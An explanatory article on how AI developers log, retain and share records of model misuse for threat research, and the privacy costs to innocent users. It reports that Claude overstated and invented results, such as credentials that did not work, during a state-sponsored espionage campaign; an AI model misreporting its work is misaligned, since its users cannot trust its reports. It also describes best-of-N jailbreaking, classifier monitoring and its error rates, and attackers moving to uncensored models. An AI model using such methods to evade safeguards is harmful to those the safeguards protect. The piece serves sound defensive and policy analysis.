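# Should AI developers keep records of misuse and share them for threat research?

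## What is a misuse log, and how long do AI developers keep one?

A misuse log is an AI developer's record of suspected abuse of its models. It contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs, the scores that automated systems gave the exchange, account details, and any notes from the company's reviewers. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their models on servers they own or rent, where every request could be stored.

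When a person uses a model to write fraudulent messages or break into a network, the developer often has the only full record of what the person asked for and what the model supplied. This makes the log valuable to anyone who studies such abuse. Developers also store the conversations of people who did nothing wrong, which can include medical worries, unpublished source code and legal secrets. Keeping logs longer or sharing them more widely helps people investigate abuse, but it also slightly increases the privacy risk for everyone else in them.

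### From a prompt to a stored record

Suppose a man with a paid chatbot account asks the model to write a short text message from a bank about an unusual payment, and it does. The request looks ordinary, since banks send such messages all day. The company's servers now hold the prompt, the reply, the time and an account identifier, and probably more. ConductAtlas, which publishes summaries of companies' terms, lists IP addresses, device identifiers and payment information among the data that Anthropic collects from users of its consumer products.

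A few minutes later the man asks for a web page that imitates the bank's and forwards any one-time code a visitor types in. A classifier, a program that scores how likely a conversation is to be a given kind of abuse, processes the exchange. Suppose it scored the first request 0.08 for fraud and scores this one 0.93, above the company's threshold of 0.80. The system then flags the conversation, which marks it as a possible breach of the usage policy. A person can also flag a conversation. The system adds the score, the category of abuse, the classifier version and the time of the flag to the record.

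A classifier can also intervene immediately. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and notified the user. The company acknowledged that it had tuned them cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This kind of intervention needs no stored record because the classifier acts while the request is being processed, so a developer can block abuse without keeping evidence of it.

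In the invented case, a human reviewer then opens the conversation. She sees that the innocent first request was meant to set up the second, notes that she found no sign of an authorised security test, and closes the account. The company adds her note and decision to the record, along with the date and reason for the ban. A careful company also records that she opened the file. The company may also keep some payment card details so it can recognise the man if he signs up again.

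The developer then stores the record, and may keep some parts longer than others. Under Anthropic's policy page for consumer accounts, *How long do you store my data?*, the company can keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If Anthropic flagged the man's chat on 1 March 2026, it could keep the text until March 2028 and the scores until March 2033. For the last five years, it might have a score that marks him as a probable fraudster but no text to check it against.

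### Keeping, studying, passing on, opening up

Four decisions now await the company, and people often confuse them.

An AI developer has to decide whether to keep a record of misuse at all and, if so, how long to keep it before deleting it, which is called the retention period. The choice depends partly on data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose.

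A company must decide separately whether to study the record in-house. Staff might compare the fake bank page with other flagged conversations and find the same wording in six accounts. This is threat research, the study of who abuses a technology, how, and with what effect, in order to defend against it. Such research raises the issue of purpose limitation, the principle that a company may not take data collected for one purpose and use them for an incompatible one. Training a model on a fraudster's chats may or may not be compatible with catching the fraudster. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Anthropic's consumer privacy policy of January 2026 lets the company train on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out of training. Such arrangements risk function creep, the gradual use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it.

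A company rarely needs to share a whole conversation with other companies. It can instead send a signal, which is any piece of information that helps another company find abuse, such as a web address, an account name or a prompt. Security teams call a technical trace of an attack an indicator if others can search for it in their own systems, as they could with the address of the fake bank page. A signal can also be a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If two companies compute the same hash, they know they hold the same file without either having to send it. This matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries, usually even for research.

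Sharing the log with outside researchers reveals the most, because a researcher studying how the fraud developed needs the conversation itself. A vetted researcher is an outsider whom a regulator or company has approved, under a law or contract, to see data that the public cannot. The company could replace the man's name with a code before sharing the file, but the data would then be pseudonymised, because someone could still link the code to him. Data are anonymous only when nobody can reasonably link them to a person, and free-flowing chat is hard to anonymise.

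Keeping, studying and sharing misuse records are separate choices. A developer might keep flagged chats for two years, study them closely and share nothing. It might also send a web address from a chat to other companies within an hour and delete the chat that evening, so sharing a signal doesn't require long storage. But erasing everything after a day prevents anyone from studying those conversations later, whether or not the developer intended that.

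### The periods now in force

Many business customers use a model through an API, the interface that connects their own software to it. Business customers have long been able to negotiate how developers store their data, and some negotiate zero data retention, a contract under which the developer does not store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing neither at rest after the company returns the response.

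Zero data retention agreements still let developers keep some data. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with these agreements, to enforce its usage policy, and may hold flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI commits to retaining no prompts or responses after it has processed a request, except images flagged as possible CSAM. It keeps those for manual review because the law requires it to report apparent CSAM.

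The periods in the table come from the companies' own documents, including Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Covered Models*, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. "Covered Models" is Anthropic's label for its most capable models, beginning with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from several developers through Bedrock. The Google and Microsoft rows cover only the Claude models those companies host, not their own models, such as Google's Gemini.

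| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies up to 5 years if the user allows training | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Not offered |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | By agreement |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At least 30 days by default | Longer during a safety investigation | Temporary, for eligible customers |
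| OpenAI, API under zero data retention | None after processing | None, except images flagged as possible CSAM | For eligible customers |
| AWS Bedrock, most OpenAI models | No abuse-detection copy | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers may ask |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | Possible human review by AWS | Eligible customers, through 31 December 2026 |
| Google Cloud, Claude Covered Models | 30 days, inside Google's cloud | Longer during a safety investigation | As for other Covered Models |
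| Microsoft Foundry, Claude Covered Models | 30 days, switched on for each Azure subscription | Longer during a safety investigation | As for other Covered Models |

The 30 days in the first row start when a user deletes a chat, so a chat that nobody deletes has no fixed deletion date. Declining to let Anthropic train on one's chats does not start the 30 days. It only prevents Anthropic from keeping a copy for five years.

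Anthropic's statements about API data retention are also hard to reconcile. The company states in its developer documentation that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, but in its privacy centre it promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them. A customer whose obligations depend on the difference would want a contract to specify which applies.

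Retention periods have also grown. Under an older, undated policy, *Data input controls and audit*, Anthropic kept business customers' prompts for 90 days when they might have broken its rules. The limit is now two years. AWS keeps flagged OpenAI traffic for 30 days for automated abuse detection. The companies do broadly similar work, so these differences suggest that the length depends more on policy and interest in later investigation than on technical need. Courts can override these limits. In 2025, in a copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted.

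### The June 2026 rule for Mythos-class models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. At launch, Anthropic added a new condition that it would retain all prompts and outputs on "Mythos-class" models, its name for this tier of capability, for 30 days, wherever a customer used them.

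The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. It affected businesses with zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode agreements those businesses had already negotiated and had no opt-out. A business could turn on retention for a single workspace and leave the rest of its traffic unstored, but a request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returned an error.

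Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The company's example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, 300 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that judges each request alone cannot connect these attempts, but a system that stores a month of traffic can detect that they came from the same person. Anthropic made the same case for state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, and added at the launch that the stored data would help it find and reduce false positives.

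It attached several controls:

- By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A person may look only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag.
- A small set of approved reviewers does the reading, and a tamper-proof log, which they cannot suppress or alter, records each time they open something.
- Deletion after 30 days is automatic unless the safety systems have flagged the material or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.
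- Anthropic will not train new Claude models on the data or use them for any purpose unrelated to safety.
- Eligible organisations may hold the encryption keys themselves and receive logs of access.

These constraints do limit casual reading, but they limit what gets kept less, since flagged conversations are exempt from the 30-day limit and Anthropic decides what to flag. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, objected that neither company had disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge whether something is a cyberattack or unsafe.

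Customers objected quickly. Many had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data inside Amazon's systems, away from the model's developer. At launch AWS told them that once they opted into retention, their data would leave its "data and security boundary". Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that this removed the main reason to use Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies, and complained that security teams had received no warning before the retention setting went live. A German practitioner on Reddit called the rule a "deal breaker". Another commenter asked how a healthcare firm could lawfully use the model when its patient-data agreement was with AWS, not Anthropic.

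Microsoft, which resells Claude models, limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to a report in *The Verge* that Reuters relayed on 10 June. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI progress with secret test questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It requires zero data retention from every company whose models it tests, because a question is no longer a useful test once it leaks. A blanket rule can therefore affect many kinds of user, including some whose data few people would call sensitive in the way that medical records are.

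The rule first applied only briefly, because on 12 June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models, citing a US export control directive. Access resumed later. The arrangement on Bedrock has since changed. According to AWS's current documentation, Amazon stores and processes the retained data itself, does any human review, and shares nothing with the model's developer.

### A log in the customer's hands

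On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across related requests while keeping zero data retention. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems examine the content, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can act against an account on that basis, and the customer may choose to share the underlying text to appeal or to help an investigation.

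In a risk report that month, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business to any competitor without a similar one. It still called the rule essential. About two weeks later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic offered to let businesses keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, and it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until that system was ready. More than 100 customers, including large American banks, had helped design it. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models under the June terms.

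Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on 9 November 2026, and 30-day retention remains the default for it. However, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta that month, lets customers keep the data in their own storage. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Automated systems analyse the stored conversations and, when they find a suspicious pattern, create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains neither prompts nor responses, and no one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations.

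Anthropic's retreat separates the claim that traffic should be stored from the claim that the developer should store it, which its June rule had joined. Best-of-N attacks and long espionage campaigns are reasons to store traffic somewhere for a few weeks, as both companies now accept, but they don't show that the developer has to store it. Leaving storage to customers does make some misuse harder to detect. Anthropic itself had argued that sophisticated misuse can spread over many accounts, and an intruder using stolen credentials at five customers would leave only part of the pattern in each customer's private store. Anthropic's announcement did not explain how the system would join the pieces. It is also unclear what an alert achieves when the customer receiving it is the one misbehaving. OpenAI's design handles that case better because OpenAI receives its own signal.

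For threat research, this change in who holds the records matters more than how long they are kept. Under these systems, the developer of a frontier model no longer holds the full record of what its largest business customers do, so a researcher studying an attack that ran through a bank's account would have to ask the bank for the record.

### Models that leave the developer no log

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. The prompts don't reach the developer's servers, so the developer has nothing to score, flag or store, and it can't identify or ban users. The person running the model may keep a log, but someone using it for fraud has little reason to.

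A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could keep records in the developer's place, but it may choose not to. AWS holds flagged traffic for up to 30 days on most OpenAI models in Bedrock. It exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released for download. Developers' logs therefore omit some misuse, perhaps by the more careful users, since people who expect a company to keep and read records have a reason to use a model where none are kept.

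## What do logs reveal that other evidence does not?

When someone misuses a model on the developer's own servers, the log can capture the preparation as well as the result. No developer can see misuse that happens on private copies of open-weight models. The invented man in the earlier example asked a chatbot for a bank's text message and then for a page that collects one-time codes. The bank would probably learn of the page after customers had lost money. Its investigators could copy the page, trace the server and add up the losses, but they would not know that he had asked for the text message first, that his first three pages had failed, or that someone on another account had requested the same page in nearly the same words.

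In logged requests, users often state or nearly state a purpose before anyone suffers a loss. The order of requests helps analysts distinguish a curious student from someone with a target. Failed attempts show what the model could not do for the attacker, and incident reports seldom contain them because a failed attack usually has no victim to report it. Shared wording or infrastructure can also connect accounts that look unrelated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company's investigations focus on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

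*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives some idea of how much preparation the records contain. The analysts summarised 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, then matched the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Of the account holders, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others in the network. Malware development happens on the attacker's side, where a victim's investigators have nothing to examine. The analysts also designed their risk score to register people with clear intent and working malware but no known victim, who would not appear in an incident database.

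### Tests, forums and forensics

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions: whether an AI system could serve a malicious purpose, how well it would do so, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice. Capability tests, in which researchers give a model harmful or near-harmful tasks under controlled conditions, address the first two questions but cannot answer the third, which requires evidence of observed use. Logs are one of several sources of that evidence. The table adapts a comparison in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on what defenders can learn about attackers' use of AI.

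| Evidence | What researchers can learn | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | How well a model performs set tasks, in comparable numbers | Live defenders, attackers' own tools, actual use |
| Defensive work, such as AI searches for software flaws | Performance on real code | Attackers' aims; results that companies keep private |
| Open-source attack tools | Techniques that anyone can try | Stronger private tools |
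| Underground forums | Demand, prices and opinions | Skilled attackers, who rarely post |
| Forensics after an attack | Events on the victim's systems, and the damage | Preparation, failures and often whether AI took part |
| Developers' logs | Requests, replies and their order | Other providers, private models and most consequences |

Forums and logs can give different impressions of the same period. The essay cites a study by Dupont and colleagues of criminals' online conversations from January to July 2025, which found the participants generally sceptical that AI helped with attacks. Yet Anthropic's analysts found hundreds of accounts worth studying in the year from March 2025. Both findings can be true because the people who complain about a tool in a forum may not be the people who use it most. But a researcher with only the forum posts would have had little reason to expect what the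 logs contained.

Forensics is a stronger alternative to developers' logs because investigators can examine the damage, but they have difficulty establishing what AI contributed. *Spy vs. spy*, by Cisco's threat-intelligence group Talos, reports that most of the benefits attackers get from generative AI are impossible to determine from finished malware. Victims' own records may also be poor. Insufficient logging limited investigators in 18% of the incidents Talos handled in one quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Phishing reclaims the top initial access spot, attackers experiment with AI tools* (2026).

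Even good forensic analysts often have to infer that an attacker used AI. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found criminals using a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. The analysts "believe" that AI helped to develop it. The security firm Volexity similarly inferred that a group it linked to China had used a language model, from the speed and variety of the group's campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, published by The Stack, reports Volexity's warning that no single data point could prove this.

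A developer with the relevant log can see directly that its model was used, but it may know little about the victim. Google can sometimes link the two by comparing logs from its Gemini models with malware that investigators recover from real incidents, but few other organisations have both sources.

### Anthropic's espionage report and its critics

The best-known log investigation began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Investigators mapped the operation over ten days and banned accounts as they identified them. From the pace and volume of requests, they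 estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work. The human operators approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take.

The investigators also found that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. A victim could hardly have discovered this from its own systems. It may be among the most useful facts in the report for estimating how close AI is to conducting attacks unaided.

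Anthropic published an account of the campaign's phases and how the work was divided between the operators and the model. It did not name the victims or the attackers' tools. It also did not release the counts behind the 80–90% estimate, so outsiders could not recalculate it.

Security researchers objected most to the lack of indicators. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* notes that these let other organisations recognise that the same campaign has hit them. One consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic "didn't give defenders a single IOC" (indicator of compromise). Another researcher, who writes as djnn, said a normal report would include domain names, file hashes and phishing addresses, and asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network. Volexity had included indicators in its own report, published a month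 before Anthropic's. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to have open-source models regulated out of existence.

The critics were right that defenders could do little with the report. Readers had to take Anthropic's word that the campaign happened, though that is not a reason to doubt it. Leaving out file hashes is understandable, because the attackers relied mostly on common open-source testing tools, and legitimate testers' copies would have the same hashes. That reason does not apply to the addresses of any servers the attackers controlled. Anthropic said in the report that it had notified authorities and industry partners and had shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, so some defenders may have received indicators privately.

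Anthropic's later practice partly addressed the complaint. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for a Russian espionage case and names the malware. The company also published snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Outsiders could compare part of the Russian case with other evidence, because in July Microsoft had described the same attack on hotel Wi-Fi guests.

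The September report also shows how logs can link the people behind different accounts. Anthropic had found several clusters of accounts whose owners used different tools and seemed to work separately. By comparing their methods and aims, its analysts concluded that they belonged to one operation, run by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. Account data could have misled the analysts. One attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an AI key stolen in an earlier intrusion, so the name on that account would have been a victim's.

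### Propagandists who wrote to their superiors

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence operations, a Russian one called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines". Much of what OpenAI learned about Dark Clark came from the operators' office paperwork. They mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for an unidentified superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) pointed out that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use ChatGPT to produce campaign material.

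Those internal reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform in Latin America that the operators appeared to control through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published material seemed to be the employees' original research. An outsider scanning the web for machine-written propaganda would therefore have missed most of it.

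The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist personas and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Outsiders can check the details OpenAI published in this case, since anyone can look up a byline, an article or a research centre. But they cannot read the chats, and they have little way to confirm that the "Dark Clark" operators were in Russia, because those operators hid their location with virtual private networks.

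Progress reports are also flawed evidence because people writing to a superior have reason to exaggerate. In the logged reports, the operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI looked for traces of this impact on the public web. It found that stories planted in established media seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

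Outsiders had more evidence in an earlier case. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an expert community in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations then reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had ever heard of the institute. This is good evidence that the institute was deceptive, but it does not establish who ran it.

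Logs sometimes describe misuse that took place elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) discusses a ChatGPT user whose status updates described a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff. The operation used locally installed models instead of OpenAI's, but OpenAI could match parts of the description to public material. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they concealed their activity. These finds are valuable, but they depended on users entering the updates and reports into ChatGPT.

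The public also depends on the company's willingness to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reviewed what the main developers disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published accounts of misuse, and Google had published one on Gemini. The institute found no such report on Meta's frontier models, and none from xAI.

### Chat logs that hackers left exposed

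Chat logs can come from hackers' machines as well as from developers. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save a history of prompts on the user's machine. In August 2026 Talos published a study of such files. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported that the researchers found them after attackers had accidentally exposed them online.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes its evidence only as "a significant corpus", without the number of files or attackers, but it gives counts for some cases. Five sessions documented a bulk-mail business. Another 64 came from a Brazilian Portuguese speaker who tested websites for weaknesses, and in these the model issued more than 500 commands. Two very long sessions by a Chinese speaker contained over 4,200 actions by the AI assistant. For a French speaker who harvested credentials, Talos had no conversations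 and worked from instruction files, tools and output. Those files contained a list of 9,180 hosts and data from 54 targets.

The files record an unusual number of failures. The Brazilian operator's assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords against a login page without success. The Chinese speaker's assistant repeatedly attacked a public server and seemed to crash it, but never gained control. The bulk-mail operator spent much of his time asking the AI to fix faults it had introduced. Someone who read only about successful attacks would think these tools were much more capable.

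Intent was hard to judge even from a full transcript. The Brazilian operator worked in a test environment and supplied a report attributed to a security company, which suggests paid consulting work. But the operator also acknowledged that a server did not belong to the target and later tested passwords on it anyway. Talos did not reach a conclusion about this operator's intent. It judged another user, who had listed more than 40 findings for a private bug-bounty programme, to be a legitimate researcher.

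The evidence of harm also varied from case to case. The mail operator's assistant drafted political messages to promote a mobile game, but Talos could not confirm that anyone had sent them. In a case of illicit cryptocurrency mining, payment records confirmed that the scheme had earned money. The recovered conversations showed that the miner used AI for other work, but did not connect AI to the mining tools.

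Talos often had the tools and their output as well as the conversation, so this sample is good evidence that particular things happened. It is poor evidence of how common they are, because every subject had made a security mistake and Talos chose its cases to cover a range of activity. The sample may also bias Talos's conclusion that models' safeguards offered little protection. An attacker whom a model turned away at once would leave few files to find, so the collection probably over-represents people who got help.

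The exposed files do have one advantage over a developer's log, since they can show an attacker moving from one model to another. A Spanish-speaking operator met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one, and the operator's AI agent later copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first developer's log would have ended with its model pushing back, so an analyst there might have counted the case as a success.

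### How long a pattern takes to appear

Suppose a user sends one telling request every ten days and no classifier flags any of them. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days has about three of these requests on record at a time. A developer that keeps conversations for two years eventually has 73. If an analyst needs five to recognise the pattern, she can see it only in the two-year records.

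The example supports keeping records for longer than 30 days, but only weakly supports keeping them for two years. Five requests at ten-day intervals span 40 days, so a six-week store would be enough. To hold *n* requests that arrive *d* days apart, a store has to keep them for longer than (*n* − 1) × *d* days. A 30-day store can therefore hold all five requests if they arrive up to about a week apart, and a two-year store can do so if they arrive up to six months apart.

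The need for the longer period therefore depends on how slowly real campaigns move. The campaigns in the published reports were often fast. The Chinese espionage group made several requests per second at its peak, and the attacker with the stolen key was active for three weeks. But the companies found these cases with the records they had. If they delete the records of slow campaigns before anyone can recognise them, those campaigns won't appear in the threat reports either, so the reports are weak evidence of how many slow campaigns exist.

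Keeping logs for longer also makes it more likely that innocent requests will look like a pattern. If a security teacher innocently sends a similar request about once every hundred days, at random, the chance of finding at least five in a 30-day store at a given moment is less than one in 60,000. In a two-year store it is about 85%. A developer that lengthened its retention period but kept the same threshold would soon suspect the teacher. It would need to consider the rate of requests, or what else the person was doing, instead of just the count.

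Current policies do not fit the example well. Anthropic's two-year limit applies only to flagged text, so under its June 2026 rule these requests would be deleted after 30 days. A developer could keep a dated low-level score for each request and delete the text, which would still let an analyst count the five requests. Guru and colleagues drew their techniques from summaries of each account, which suggests that some research covering a full year does not need the raw conversations at the analysis stage, although nobody can correct a bad summary once the text is deleted.

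### Who is missing from the logs

Keeping logs for longer does not help researchers study misuse that the developer never recognises. Suppose 900 clumsy offenders and 100 careful ones use a model, and classifiers catch 60% of the clumsy and 10% of the careful. The developer then has records of 540 clumsy offenders and 10 careful ones. Careful people make up a tenth of the offenders but less than 2% of the records, so a researcher who studied only flagged accounts would conclude that misuse was almost entirely amateurish.

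Real collections pass through more than one such filter. Guru and colleagues selected 832 banned accounts from a larger number because these had enough detail to classify. Anthropic described its September 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse".

Selection can also distort a trend. In the 832 accounts, the share that Anthropic's analysts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The analysts acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Selection alone would explain the rise only if riskier accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk accounts, as they were before. That is a large change for six months, and the analysts also saw more requests typical of someone already inside a network. Some of the increase is probably real,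 but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

Other gaps arise when attackers work across several platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Each developer then has records of only some of the activity, which it may not recognise as part of an attack unless another company shares what it knows.

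These gaps may widen. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave hosted models if open-weight ones become comparably cost-effective or if safeguards become too restrictive. Stricter safeguards could then reduce misuse on a developer's service while moving some of it to models where the developer cannot log it. If a developer banned half as many accounts next year, it could not tell from its own logs how many attackers had given up and how many had gone elsewhere.

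## What can happen to users whose conversations are kept?

Misuse logs include many people who have done nothing wrong, because abuse is rare and even an accurate classifier can flag far more innocent conversations than abusive ones. The logs also miss many careful offenders.

### Why a misuse log contains so many innocent people

Suppose a developer handles a million conversations, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That gives 90 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right.

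A human reviewer then reads all the flagged conversations. Suppose she upholds 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Abusive | Innocent | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| After human review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The reviewer cleared 98% of the innocent conversations she read, but more than half of the flags she upheld were wrong. Without the reviewer, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent conversations if half of its flags were to be right. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common abuse is, which a developer can only estimate. If 1,000 of the million conversations were abusive, about 15% of the classifier's flags would be right.

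If the company keeps every conversation the classifier flagged, including those the reviewer cleared, about 98% of the conversations in its misuse log will be innocent.

False flags also fall mostly on people whose work, studies or distress lead them to write about harm. A novelist may ask how a character could poison a guest, and a biology student may ask how a toxin enters a cell. A security tester with a client's permission may request the same fake login page as a fraudster. People in distress may describe hurting themselves or someone they are angry with, without intending to do it. Even full transcripts do not always settle such cases, as Cisco's analysts found with the Brazilian operator.

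A classifier can also wrongly flag the same user many times. If the novelist has 200 conversations a year and it wrongly flags 5% of them, she gets ten flags. A reviewer might treat these as ten separate pieces of evidence, although all ten conversations were about the same book.

The published error rates are mostly for blocked replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. If nearly all of those extra refusals were mistakes, that would be about 3,800 mistakes per million conversations, close to the invented figure above. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later version, or about 500 per million, which is much lower but still more than five times the 90 abusive conversations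 caught in the example. A developer may also set a lower score threshold for storing a conversation than for blocking a reply, which would produce more false flags than these rates suggest.

### Strangers reading intimate conversations

In the example, a stranger read roughly 5,000 innocent conversations before deciding that nearly all of them were harmless. Her decision protects those users from a ban, but she has still read what they wrote.

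The conversations can be very personal. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) listed some of the things people bring to ChatGPT, including intimate letters to partners, questions about their immigration status and their personal finances. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes plans to restrict human review to serious misuse. That should reduce how much reviewers read, but in an ambiguous case, someone may have to read the conversation to find out whether the misuse is serious.

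### Breaches and insiders

Chat records have leaked by accident. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories.

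A leaked misuse log could do more damage than leaked ordinary chats because it also contains accusations. A blackmailer could have both a novelist's questions about poison and the company's record that it considered her a suspect.

Employees can also abuse access that they need for their work. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of videos of female customers in bedrooms and bathrooms for months before a colleague noticed. US prosecutors accused a Twitter employee of looking up more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia. People who review an AI developer's chat logs have similar access, and a government looking for dissidents would have similar reasons to recruit one.

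### Wrongful bans that spread

Someone who is wrongly banned can lose much more than access to a chatbot. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's medical condition for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number.

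Sharing records can spread such a mistake to other companies. Suppose one developer wrongly bans the security tester and sends her email address to a second, which finds her account and bans her too. If the second developer reports its ban to the first, the first may take this as independent confirmation, although both decisions rest on the same error. Wrongful action against users is also a concern in the human rights assessment of Lantern, a program through which technology companies exchange child-safety signals.

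The risk to users depends on what the companies share. If they share file hashes and find a match, each company can examine its own copy of the file. But when one company shares an email address, the other learns only that the first suspected someone. To check that suspicion, the second company would need the conversation, and sending it would expose the user further.

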